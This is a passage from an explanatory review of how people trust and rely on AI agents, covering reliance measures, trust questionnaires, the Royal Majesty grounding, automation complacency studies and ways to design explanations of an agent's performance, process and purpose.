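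When participants without highlighting disagreed with the agent, they switched to its answer in 29.6 per cent of cases if it was right and in 28.1 per cent if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read this group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest that participants mostly kept their own answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighting, the rates were 38.9 and 30.5 per cent, which suggests that participants could to some extent tell right advice from wrong. But the experiment was too small to rule out that highlighting also lowered self-reliance, perhaps by as much as ten points.

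Researchers need both measures because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed out important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with the estimated drop in self-reliance ranging from 1 point to almost 25.

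Neither measure sets a threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues propose that reliance is appropriate if the person and the agent together do better than either would alone. The bookkeeper fails this test because the 76 achieved with the agent is better than the bookkeeper's own 62 but worse than the agent's 80. The participants in the hotel experiment also failed it, because the agent's advice did not make them reliably more accurate.

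Asking for a first answer changes the task. Outside experiments, people often see an agent's advice before they have made up their minds, and someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly.

### What studies now measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, published up to 2025, that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, in at least part of the study, but the most common measure was still the accuracy of the final decisions.

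| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Share of decisions that agree with the agent | 8 |
| Share of first answers switched to the agent's | 8 |

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on an agent, but not whether they should. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance than under-reliance. An experimenter who measures only over-reliance can mistake a general loss of trust for an improvement, because people who reject more advice of every kind also reject more wrong advice.

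The review sorts the studies by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten take the traditional view, which, like the acceptance table, covers only the advice and the final decision. Ten take the view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two follow a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, who use all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, they count cases in which the agent confirms a mistake the person has already made.

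Studies can also use the same word for different quantities. In the acceptance table, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Raees and Papangelis instead count the right first answers that the person changes to wrong ones because of the advice, and divide by all cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree. The bookkeeper disagrees with the agent in 42 cases, so by this definition over-reliance rises from 5 to 19 per cent, while in the acceptance table it rises from 50 to 80 per cent for the same decisions. A reader who compares percentages from two papers without checking the denominators may therefore see a large difference in behaviour where there is none.

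Summary scores can hide the pattern in the worked example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers separated right advice from wrong, they found that participants overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher overall score is not evidence that participants became better at telling the two apart.

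### Asking people how much they trust an agent

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. The most widely used questionnaire in human factors comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), who built it from words that people associated with trust and distrust. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust.

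*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes the original scoring, in which researchers reverse the distrust ratings and add them to the trust ratings. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, although someone can be confident in an agent in some respects and wary of it in others. A bookkeeper who answers 6 to all 12 statements averages 4.3 after the reversal, close to the 4.0 of a colleague who has no strong feelings and answers 4 throughout.

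In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the 12 items had a high internal consistency of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. This means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, but it does not show that the statements measure trust as Lee and See define it.

Chancey and colleagues (2017) instead started from Lee and See's three bases of trust. They adapted a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, using its items on perceived reliability to measure performance, perceived understandability to measure process, and faith to measure purpose.

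In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the two questionnaires by reanalysing data from earlier experiments, in which 129 students worked with an imperfect warning system in simple flight simulations. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. They found three distinct factors in the Chancey scale (performance, process and purpose) and two in the Jian scale (trust and distrust). The two questionnaires were only weakly related.

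Two experiments can therefore reach different conclusions about trust because they used different questionnaires. Someone who argues from Lee and See's theory but measures trust with the total Jian score is largely measuring something other than trust as the theory defines it. The result is more encouraging for the theory, because it shows that people who have used a system respond differently to questions about each of the three bases.

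Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* why the Chancey scale may not fully capture the three bases. Perceived reliability is only one part of performance, which also includes ability. Faith, in the questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues adapted, means confidence that the system will cope with situations it has not yet faced. A bookkeeper could have such faith without knowing why the agent's makers built it or whose interests it serves. The separate factor for purpose is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to purpose information.

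Cui and colleagues wrote their own items from Lee and See's descriptions and tested them in China on consumer products such as navigation apps and robot vacuum cleaners. They found the three expected dimensions among people who had used a product, but only two among people who had just read about one. Most of the second group judged products not yet on sale, such as highly automated cars, so the difference may be partly due to the products. But the result fits the idea that people need some experience of an agent before they can judge all three bases separately.

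Scoring the components of trust separately helps in deciding what to explain. Körber (2019) wrote a questionnaire with subscales for competence, understandability and the developers' intentions, which correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* reports a small pilot that used a questionnaire with these subscales. Participants rated the developers' intentions at 4.40 out of 5, understandability at 4.12 and performance at 3.62. Their general trust score of 3.92 does not show that their reservations were mainly about how well the platform worked. If those reservations were mistaken, evidence of the platform's accuracy would address them better than a statement of the developers' good intentions.

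None of these questionnaires measures calibration directly. A rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared with a success rate of 80 per cent, because the two have different units. Researchers can instead ask people how many of the agent's next 100 answers will be right, which puts trust and capability on the same scale but covers only beliefs about performance. They can also vary the agent's reliability and see how much the ratings change in response, which measures resolution.

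### Whether to aim at trust or reliance

It matters whether an experimenter measures trust or reliance, because trust ratings do not predict reliance closely. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose with reliability twice as fast as dependence did. A designer who checked only the ratings would overestimate how far people had adjusted their behaviour.

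Questions about reliance itself predict behaviour somewhat better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the system's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. A low rating may therefore come from someone who is checking the advice carefully.

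Raees and Papangelis also object to trust ratings because people may trust an agent highly when it agrees with them, and such a rating does not show whether they would notice an error. Ratings can also fail to reflect a difference in behaviour. In the hotel experiment, participants with and without highlighted words rated their trust almost identically, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, but those with highlighting switched to correct advice more often.

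Reliance is a better measure than trust of whether an explanation improves decisions, provided that researchers report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. An over-reliance rate measures errors people made, while a trust rating at best helps to predict them. Trust is still worth measuring to find out why an explanation failed, since the table of acceptances does not separate low trust from other causes of under-reliance. Asking a bookkeeper to estimate both the agent's accuracy and their own would help to distinguish low trust from excessive self-confidence.

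The measures of reliance also rest on narrow evidence. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used people without expertise in the task, mostly crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI system. Most of the studies measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they show little about how it changes as people get to know an agent. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer that people could accept or reject. Much of what people now ask of AI systems does not fit this format. A bookkeeper who has an agent draft a letter to the tax office may keep two paragraphs and rewrite the third, and there may be no single correct letter to compare the result with.

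## Evidence of over-trust and under-trust

Most of the classic evidence of over-trust and under-trust predates these measures. It comes from accidents, factory interviews and simulator studies involving automation that had a display and perhaps a manual, but no special explanation. Researchers usually inferred trust from people's behaviour, which may have been partly due to workload, poor training or other causes.

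### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by a GPS receiver that was normally accurate to within 100 metres. Shortly after departure, the receiver lost the satellite signal because its antenna had come away from the cable (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and the autopilot followed these estimates as if they were true positions.

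The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the next evening, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship had departed some 34 hours earlier, so the crew had missed the fault for well over the 24 hours that Lee and See report.

The officers had several chances to notice the error. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. The officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS alone and kept Loran-C as a backup. On the evening of the accident, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. Glare on the water hid the object, but he told the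 captain that the ship had passed the buoy. Lookouts later reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but took no action.

The captain checked the ship's progress several times by looking at the plotted positions and at a map display that showed the ship within 200 metres of its route. But both depended on the GPS receiver, so they agreed with each other however far the ship had drifted. Only an independent source could have exposed the error. The chief officer testified to comparing GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 17 miles a few hours later.

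The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also named inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The case shows that over-reliance can persist among professionals, but accident reports can't show how common it is, because investigators examine only voyages that went wrong.

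### Monitoring automation while doing other work

The standard experiment on over-trust comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people worked on a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose system's reliability changed.

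The questionnaire experiment that the same three researchers published that year suggests that monitoring can be very poor. When reliability was constant, even the better-performing of its two groups missed nearly half of the failures.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. So they could recognise failures and were willing to look for them, but had difficulty because they had to divide their attention. A system that behaves steadily is an obvious one to watch less. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a pilot who watches a dependable system all the time will neglect something else. An accurate figure for the system's reliability would help the pilot decide how often to look, but would not free up any attention.

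An earlier experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found no such effect. Participants monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid that flagged possible conflicts between aircraft and occasionally missed one. They detected the conflicts it missed about as efficiently as people with no aid. Monitoring was their main task, which may be why the aid did not make them worse at it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency among both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found automation bias in both groups, which leads people to miss problems that an aid has not flagged (errors of omission) or to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). Neither training nor instructions prevented these errors.

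Monitoring also depends on how noticeable the indicators of the automation's state are, according to Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*. On the Royal Majesty, the crucial state was whether the GPS receiver still had a satellite signal. An officer who knew that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning would have had a reason to check Loran-C, however reliable GPS had been on earlier voyages.

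### Rejected controllers and ignored alarms

The paper mill operators in Zuboff's 1988 study who rejected automated controllers are the usual example of under-trust. The move to a control room had taken away the sights, sounds and smells that operators knew how to judge.

It is less clear how far the operators under-trusted the controllers. That depends on how well each controller ran its machine and how well the operator could run it by hand, which interviews do not establish. An operator who could hear a fault before it appeared on a screen had good reason to prefer the old method. Another might have lacked that skill and simply disliked the change, but both would have behaved the same way.

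False alarms raise a similar difficulty. In the earlier example of a rare fault, pilots heard about ten false alarms for each true one, so a pilot who believes that only one alarm in 11 is real has well-calibrated trust. Even so, the pilot should investigate each alarm if missing a fault would be more than 11 times as bad as making a check. With a possible engine fire it nearly always would be, so ignoring the alarm would be a mistake even though the pilot's low trust in it is accurate.

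### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to stake their earnings on it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. It fits later evidence that failures lower trust more than successes raise it.

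Obvious errors do not always make people reject an agent, though. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), 144 people classified 15 distorted images, first alone and then with an AI model's answer in view. Each person worked with one of two models, both of which got four of the images wrong. One had been trained to do well on images that people find hard, and it tended to fail on images that people find easy, so its errors were more obvious. People misclassified about 30 per cent of the images when working alone, 24.7 per cent with the ordinary model and 14.6 per cent with the one that made obvious errors.

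The difference may come from the choice people faced. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit to one forecaster for all future cases, while Hemmer and colleagues let them accept or reject each answer. People who decide case by case can easily reject an error they spot and still use the agent's help elsewhere. Participants still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, which lowered their accuracy with the second model by about ten percentage points.

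In the other experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 101 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Some also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have. Their final estimates were off by $148,009 on average, compared with $163,080 for the model alone, even though the extra information could have tempted them to ignore the model's advice. In both experiments, the instructions were to adjust the AI's answer instead of their own, which may have encouraged reliance.

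### Experts and AI teammates in a quiz tournament

Recent work has turned to language models, and at least one study tested people who know the task well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, who drafted their AI teammates from a pool of 16. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent, and they used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind current ones. Teams knew the agents only by nicknames and received no record of their performance.

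On some questions, the AI teammates could buzz in and answer on their own, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. A team could mute an agent to stop it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Muting was a mild form of rejection, because teams could still see a muted agent's suggestions on other questions. It benefited eight of the nine teams. Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted agents with the best time in hindsight, and found that 73 per cent of muting decisions came too late and 18 per cent too early. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of 20. So when teams decided whether to let an agent act, over-reliance was more frequent, but under-reliance was more severe when it occurred. Hindsight is a demanding standard,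 since a team has to see some wrong answers before it has grounds for muting an agent.

On the other questions, the humans agreed on a first answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 42.8 per cent to 81.7 per cent. Under-reliance was the more common error here. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from the AI in 3.9 per cent of cases, while teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one in 1.7 per cent.

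These averages conceal large differences:

| Situation | Team starts wrong and misses the AI's right answer | Team starts right and switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Team confident in its first answer | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Team unsure of its first answer | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| An AI teammate agrees with the first answer | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| No AI teammate agrees with the first answer | 2.0% | 12.9% |

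In 604 of the 666 cases behind the 1.7 per cent, at least one AI teammate supported the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to change it. In the other 62 cases, teams gave up the right answer 12.9 per cent of the time. When no AI teammate agreed with them, teams were more likely to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one, the reverse of the overall result. Some of the groups are small, and the 64.5 per cent comes from only 31 cases.

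Teams also got better with experience at picking the right one when their two AI teammates disagreed. Their success rate rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent over the tournament.

### Scrutiny in everyday conversations

People who ask a chatbot for information often never find out whether the answer was right, unlike quiz players, who find out quickly. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined how people react to such answers in 98,007 real conversations, most of them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. They used a language model to sort users' next messages by whether the user checked the answer (for example, by asking for its source), challenged it by asserting an error, or carried on.

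Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. These answers gave users little evidence to inspect. While 31.9 per cent contained phrases appealing to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33 per cent included a web address.

The 28.7 per cent figure doesn't show whether people trusted the chatbots too much. Biswas and Lin did not check whether the answers were correct, and a user who carried on may have looked the claim up elsewhere or stopped believing it.

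*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews more direct evidence of both errors. In one study, people who mainly used chatbots to find information were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In another, some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though these were substantially more accurate than people's own. Fluent text may explain part of the contrast, since it can make an answer sound reasonable in a way that a prediction alone cannot.

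### Which error is more common

Gor and colleagues cite the 2025 paper by Hemmer and colleagues as a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. That paper proposes a way of measuring what people and AI gain from working together and illustrates it with the experiments on images and house prices. It is not a systematic review and does not compare how often the two errors occur. It does report that people with AI support usually perform worse than the AI would alone, which may be the source of the claim.

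The best evidence on that point is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises it, people with AI support did better on average than people without it, but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI outperformed the human, human involvement often lowered performance.

A user who scores lower than the agent alone may still over-rely on it more often than they under-rely on it. Suppose an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its user rejects ten of the right answers and corrects five of the wrong ones. The user's final score is 75, but they accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected only ten right ones, so over-reliance is the more frequent error.

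Even a complete set of results can show either under-reliance or over-reliance as the greater problem, depending on how the rates are calculated. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Across all conditions, participants rejected right advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they followed wrong advice in 15.3 per cent. Under-reliance was therefore more common as a share of all trials. But participants rejected only 28 per cent of the right advice and followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice, so by these rates over-reliance was the greater problem.

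The first comparison depends on how often the agent is right. The table applies the same two rates to agents of different accuracy:

| Agent's accuracy | Right answers rejected, per 100 decisions | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 31 |
| 75% | 21 | 15 |
| 95% | 26 | 3 |

There is no good general answer to whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common. Under-reliance becomes the more frequent error once the agent's accuracy reaches about 69 per cent, even if people respond to advice in the same way. Counting published findings would not settle the question, because more studies measure over-reliance than under-reliance, as Raees and Papangelis found. A designer would do better to measure both for a particular agent and its users.

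### What shifts the balance

In practice, people's behaviour does change with the agent's accuracy. Someone who works with an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has good reason to check it less, and may then accept nearly all of its errors. The 3 in the last row of the table could therefore be closer to 5, and the 26 much lower.

The harm from each error also changes, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mathematically. When a person and an AI system know much the same things, misuse of a weak system's advice does more harm than its information does good. With a very strong system, misuse does so much damage that it is better to let the system decide alone. Working together beats either one deciding alone only when the system's strength is between these extremes, and this range narrows as the overlap in knowledge grows.

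Skill affects both how well people can detect an agent's errors and how much they need its help. In the quiz tournament, some of the strongest teams under-relied on their AI teammates and some of the weakest over-relied on them, while teams of middling skill struck the best balance. The only team to lose points by muting its AI teammates was a strong one that muted them too aggressively. Good players have better grounds for rejecting advice, but they also tend to be confident in their wrong answers.

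Stakes determine how much each error matters. A bookkeeper who accepts a wrong expense code can correct it next month, but a ship's officers may not be able to correct an error in time. A low rate of over-reliance can therefore do more harm than a high rate of under-reliance. Higher stakes should make people more careful, but *The Decision to Verify* cites findings that people sometimes follow AI advice against clear evidence, despite bad consequences for themselves and others.

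A heavy workload can lead to either over-trust or under-trust. The participants in the flight simulation missed failures because they had other tasks, but a busy person may also leave an agent switched off because setting it up takes too long.

Laboratory experiments differ from ordinary use in most of these respects. Experimenters need enough wrong advice to analyse, so they often make agents fail more than they normally would, as in the hotel review experiment. This gives participants more chances to over-rely, but it may also make them suspicious, so that they over-rely at a lower rate than they would with an agent that seldom fails. Participants also usually have a single task and little to lose. In the house price experiment, Hemmer and colleagues paid a fixed fee of £5, with an extra pound for the top tenth. Error rates from such studies are useful for comparing two designs under the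 same conditions, but they are poor estimates of how often people will make these errors at work.

### Warnings triggered by a person's choices

Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, developed a method for correcting trust without explaining the agent. The method infers trust from people's choices, because questionnaires would interrupt their work. In tasks where someone repeatedly decides whether to leave the next step to an AI system or do it by hand, it compares the two options' chances of success. Someone who keeps choosing the AI when manual work would succeed more often is over-trusting it, and someone who does the reverse is under-trusting it. In either case, the method displays a brief prompt to reconsider, which Okamura calls a trust calibration cue.

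Okamura tested the method in three online experiments with a simulated drone. In the first, participants looked for potholes in images of a road, either by themselves or with automatic inspection, which became less reliable in bad weather. The screen included a reliability indicator. Okamura tried four types of cue, and they significantly changed the behaviour of participants who were over-trusting the automatic inspection. The second experiment alternated between conditions that led to over-trust and under-trust, and the cues worked against both. In the third, the cues also helped people steering a semi-autonomous drone in real time.

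Such a cue can break the self-reinforcing loops in which people never see the evidence that would change their minds. People can also easily overlook an indicator that is always on the screen, whereas this cue appears when they are about to make a mistake.

However, the method needs good estimates of how well both the AI and the person will do at the next step, and these can be hard to get. On the Royal Majesty, a system that judged the autopilot by its agreement with GPS would have rated it as highly reliable until the ship hit the shoal, so it would not have warned anyone. If the officers had switched to manual steering and Loran-C, the same system might have prompted them to switch back.

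Choices are also an imperfect guide to trust, since someone may leave an inspection to the drone out of boredom while knowing that its results are poor. Okamura discusses adding such influences to the calculation. A person who changes their choice whenever a cue appears may have begun to rely on the cue, which can itself be wrong, without learning when the drone is reliable.

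## Turning process, purpose and performance into explanations

Designers who use explanations to correct users' trust in an agent have to decide which facts about it to present, in what form and when. They often start with Lee and See's three bases of trust, because each one suggests a question that users may need answered.

For example, a hospital heart clinic might receive 2,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. An agent reads each letter and marks the patient as urgent (seen within two weeks) or routine (seen in about three months). A nurse then confirms or changes the mark. The nurse has only a few minutes for each letter, so it helps to know which marks to doubt.

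### Lee and See's design advice

Lee and See end their review by tentatively recommending that designers show how the automation has performed in the past, reveal intermediate results that operators can understand, and state its purpose and range of use in terms of the user's goals. They also recommend simplifying the algorithm and training people in the automation's expected reliability, mechanisms and intended use.

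In the clinic, the intermediate results could be the symptoms, dates and test values that the agent extracts from a letter before marking it. A nurse who sees "chest pain" in the list and "no chest pain" in the letter has caught an error without understanding the rest of the software. A simplified agent might just add up points for ten symptoms. The nurse could check the sum by hand, but the agent would probably miss more patients with unusual symptoms. Describing the agent's purpose as "helps us see adults with possible heart failure sooner" relates it to the nurse's goals, unlike "triage support tool".

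Lee and See also advise designers to show how past performance depends on the situation, and to help people recognise which situation they are in. They cite some direct support for this advice from work by Masalonis in 2000, in which training about when decision aids were reliable made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate. They deduce much of their other advice from their model. Because people infer one basis of trust from another, a design that makes these inferences easier should improve trust.

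According to Chen and colleagues, John Lee proposed in 2012 that displays should show all three bases and their history, and he favoured integrated displays to limit the operator's workload. The history is useful because the three can change at different times. If the clinic's supplier updates the agent in June, its record from January to May describes the earlier version. A nurse can discount that record only if the display also shows the date of the update.

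### A statement for each basis

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, turned the three bases into sentences a factory robot might say. For purpose, the robot tells a worker that it can lift and move parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense whether someone is in its workspace. For process, it says that it follows pre-programmed schedules and cannot move objects outside them. For performance, it says that it places items correctly 90 per cent of the time.

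The sentence about purpose actually describes the robot's abilities and limits. It would help a worker stay safe, but it leaves out why the factory installed the robot and whose goals the robot serves.

The table applies the method to the clinic, with these reasons included under purpose.

| | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse's question** | How often is a "routine" mark wrong on letters like this? | How does the agent decide, and does that suit this letter? | What did the clinic buy the agent for, and who benefits? |
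| **Statement** | Last year 12 of 160 routine marks were wrong on scanned letters, and 8 of 1,600 on typed ones. | The agent reads the text of the letter. It does not open attachments. | The clinic uses the agent to see urgent adults sooner. It is not for children or for refusing referrals. |
| **Evidence** | Specialists' later judgements of the same patients | Engineers' tests of the same letters with and without attachments | The contract, the design specification and the ages of patients in the training data |
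| **Main moment** | At the decision | At the decision, if the letter has an attachment | At the introduction, and again if a child's letter arrives |
| **Error to correct** | Over-trust on scanned letters and under-trust on typed ones | Over-trust when the urgent finding is in an attachment | Over-trust outside the intended use, and under-trust among nurses who suspect a plan to cut appointments |

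Writing down the evidence separately from the statement exposes weak claims. The clinic can count wrong marks because specialists eventually see every patient. If the hospital refused some routine referrals, nobody would find out how many of those patients were urgent, and the figure for wrong marks would be too low.

### Local and global trust

Sanneman and Shah use the term local trust for trust with high functional specificity. In their example, a semi-autonomous vehicle has plenty of training data from motorways and little from cities, so its driver should trust it more on motorways. Because no driver will meet every possible situation while learning to use the vehicle, Sanneman and Shah also recommend global information, such as the average number of miles between failures, as a starting point for judging new situations.

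The clinic's records show how far apart the two can be:

| Letters | Urgent patients | Urgent patients the agent caught | Routine marks | Wrong routine marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 160 | 152 (95%) | 1,600 | 8 (1 in 200) |
| Scanned | 40 | 28 (70%) | 160 | 12 (about 1 in 13) |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 1,760 | 20 (1 in 88) |

A nurse who knows only the global figure of 1 in 88 will check scanned letters too rarely and typed letters too often. With the local figures, the nurse can find 12 of the 20 missed patients by reading the 160 scanned letters marked routine, which takes less than a tenth of the work of reading every routine letter.

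The global figure is still useful for a new kind of input, such as the first letter dictated to a phone, unless the agent's process gives a reason to expect worse. For example, an agent that depends on exact drug names will probably do badly if the phone misspells them.

### Explanations have an error rate too

Sanneman and Shah also argue that people need information about both how well a robot does its task and how well it explains itself. A robot might classify objects accurately and report that accuracy correctly, but explain poorly what influenced a classification or where it is likely to fail.

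Suppose the clinic's agent highlights phrases in each letter it marks urgent to explain the mark. Engineers take 100 of these letters, delete the highlighted phrases and run the agent again. The mark changes to routine for 60 letters and stays urgent for the other 40. Something else in those 40 letters was enough to produce the mark, so the highlighting was incomplete. A nurse who sees only trivial phrases highlighted in one of those letters may reject a correct mark because of a bad explanation.

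An accurate agent can still give inaccurate explanations, so designers have to measure the accuracy of its explanations separately. It is less clear how they should tell users about it. A nurse with a few minutes for each letter may not be able to keep both error rates in mind, and Sanneman and Shah did not test whether people can.

### The three levels of the transparency model

Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model, situation awareness-based agent transparency, sorts what the interface should show into three levels.

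It takes its structure from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing environment by perceiving its elements, understanding what these mean together, and projecting what will happen next. It also draws on Lee's 2012 proposal and on the belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff developed to describe software agents by their information about the world, their goals and the plans they have adopted.

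The table shows the levels with a scanned letter from the clinic.

| Level | What the interface shows | Example | Bases of trust involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Letter read, proposed mark: routine | Purpose, process and performance |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints on it | No warning symptoms in the text, attachment not read | Process and past performance |
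| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Three-month wait, about a 1 in 13 chance that the patient is urgent | Past performance and reliability |

There happen to be three levels and three bases, but they don't correspond one to one. Chen and colleagues put the agent's current goal, planning process and current performance all at level 1, and they list its past performance at both level 2 and level 3. The bases sort facts about an agent by kind, and many of those facts hold from one task to the next. The levels follow an operator's understanding of the present task, from what is happening to what will happen.

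Chen and colleagues also use "purpose" in a different sense from Lee and See. They repeat Lee and See's definition, which refers to the designers' intent, but their example is an uncrewed vehicle's current purpose of detecting threats along a route. A nurse could have all three levels of information about a letter and still not know that the designers never meant the agent for children. A designer who follows the levels needs to state the agent's intended use separately.

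In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require levels of transparency to build on each other this way. An operator with little time might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3). They also expect more information on the screen to increase workload, and suggest using graphics to reduce it. In one design they describe, vehicles appear larger the sooner they can reach a target, and faded if they lack the right equipment. The operator can then see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. Later experiments tested displays built on the model's levels.

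### What to show at each moment

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, start with a single parole decision in which the examiner favours release and an agent recommends refusal. Even if the examiner knows that the agent was right in 99 per cent of tests, the examiner cannot tell from that figure whether this prisoner is the one case in 100 it gets wrong, or whether the prisoner resembles the people in the test data at all.

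Their survey identifies seven kinds of content that can help: similar past cases, changes to the input that would have altered the result, the inputs that mattered most, the estimated chance of being right, past success rates, uncertainty about the case, and the logic behind the result. None of the seven covers why the agent was built. The survey included only information that an agent provides about individual decisions, and purpose seldom changes from one decision to the next. A designer who used only this list could write detailed explanations that never mention whose interests the agent serves.

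Cancro and colleagues treat content separately from its form (words, numbers or graphics), from whether people can interact with it, and from its timing. Information can come before the agent acts, along with its recommendation, or afterwards. They recommend showing people, before or during the decision, signs that a case differs from the training data, because agents often fail on unfamiliar cases. This is hard because the agent has to supply evidence against its own output when its calculations have gone wrong undetected.

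After an error, an explanation should make clear which other letters the same problem affects. Suppose the nurse learns that a patient marked routine had needed urgent treatment. Each basis offers a different account of the mistake:

- **Performance:** The letter was a scan, and the error rate on scans is still about 1 in 13. The nurse has no reason to change an already accurate level of trust.
- **Process:** The urgent finding was in an attachment that the agent did not open. The nurse should trust it less on letters with attachments, but no less on others.
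- **Purpose:** The patient was 15. The clinic should stop giving the agent children's letters, and the error is poor evidence about how it handles adults.

An apology or a general reminder that the agent can make mistakes would not distinguish these cases, so the nurse might lower their trust in every letter by the same amount.

Cancro and colleagues also suggest adapting explanations to how much someone trusts the agent. They cite a proposal to give explanations to distrustful people without burdening those whose trust is already high. That would save effort but withhold explanations from people who over-trust the agent. A better rule would compare the person's trust with the agent's reliability on the case at hand, much as Okamura's method compares people's choices with that reliability.

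### Compressing the evidence into a cue

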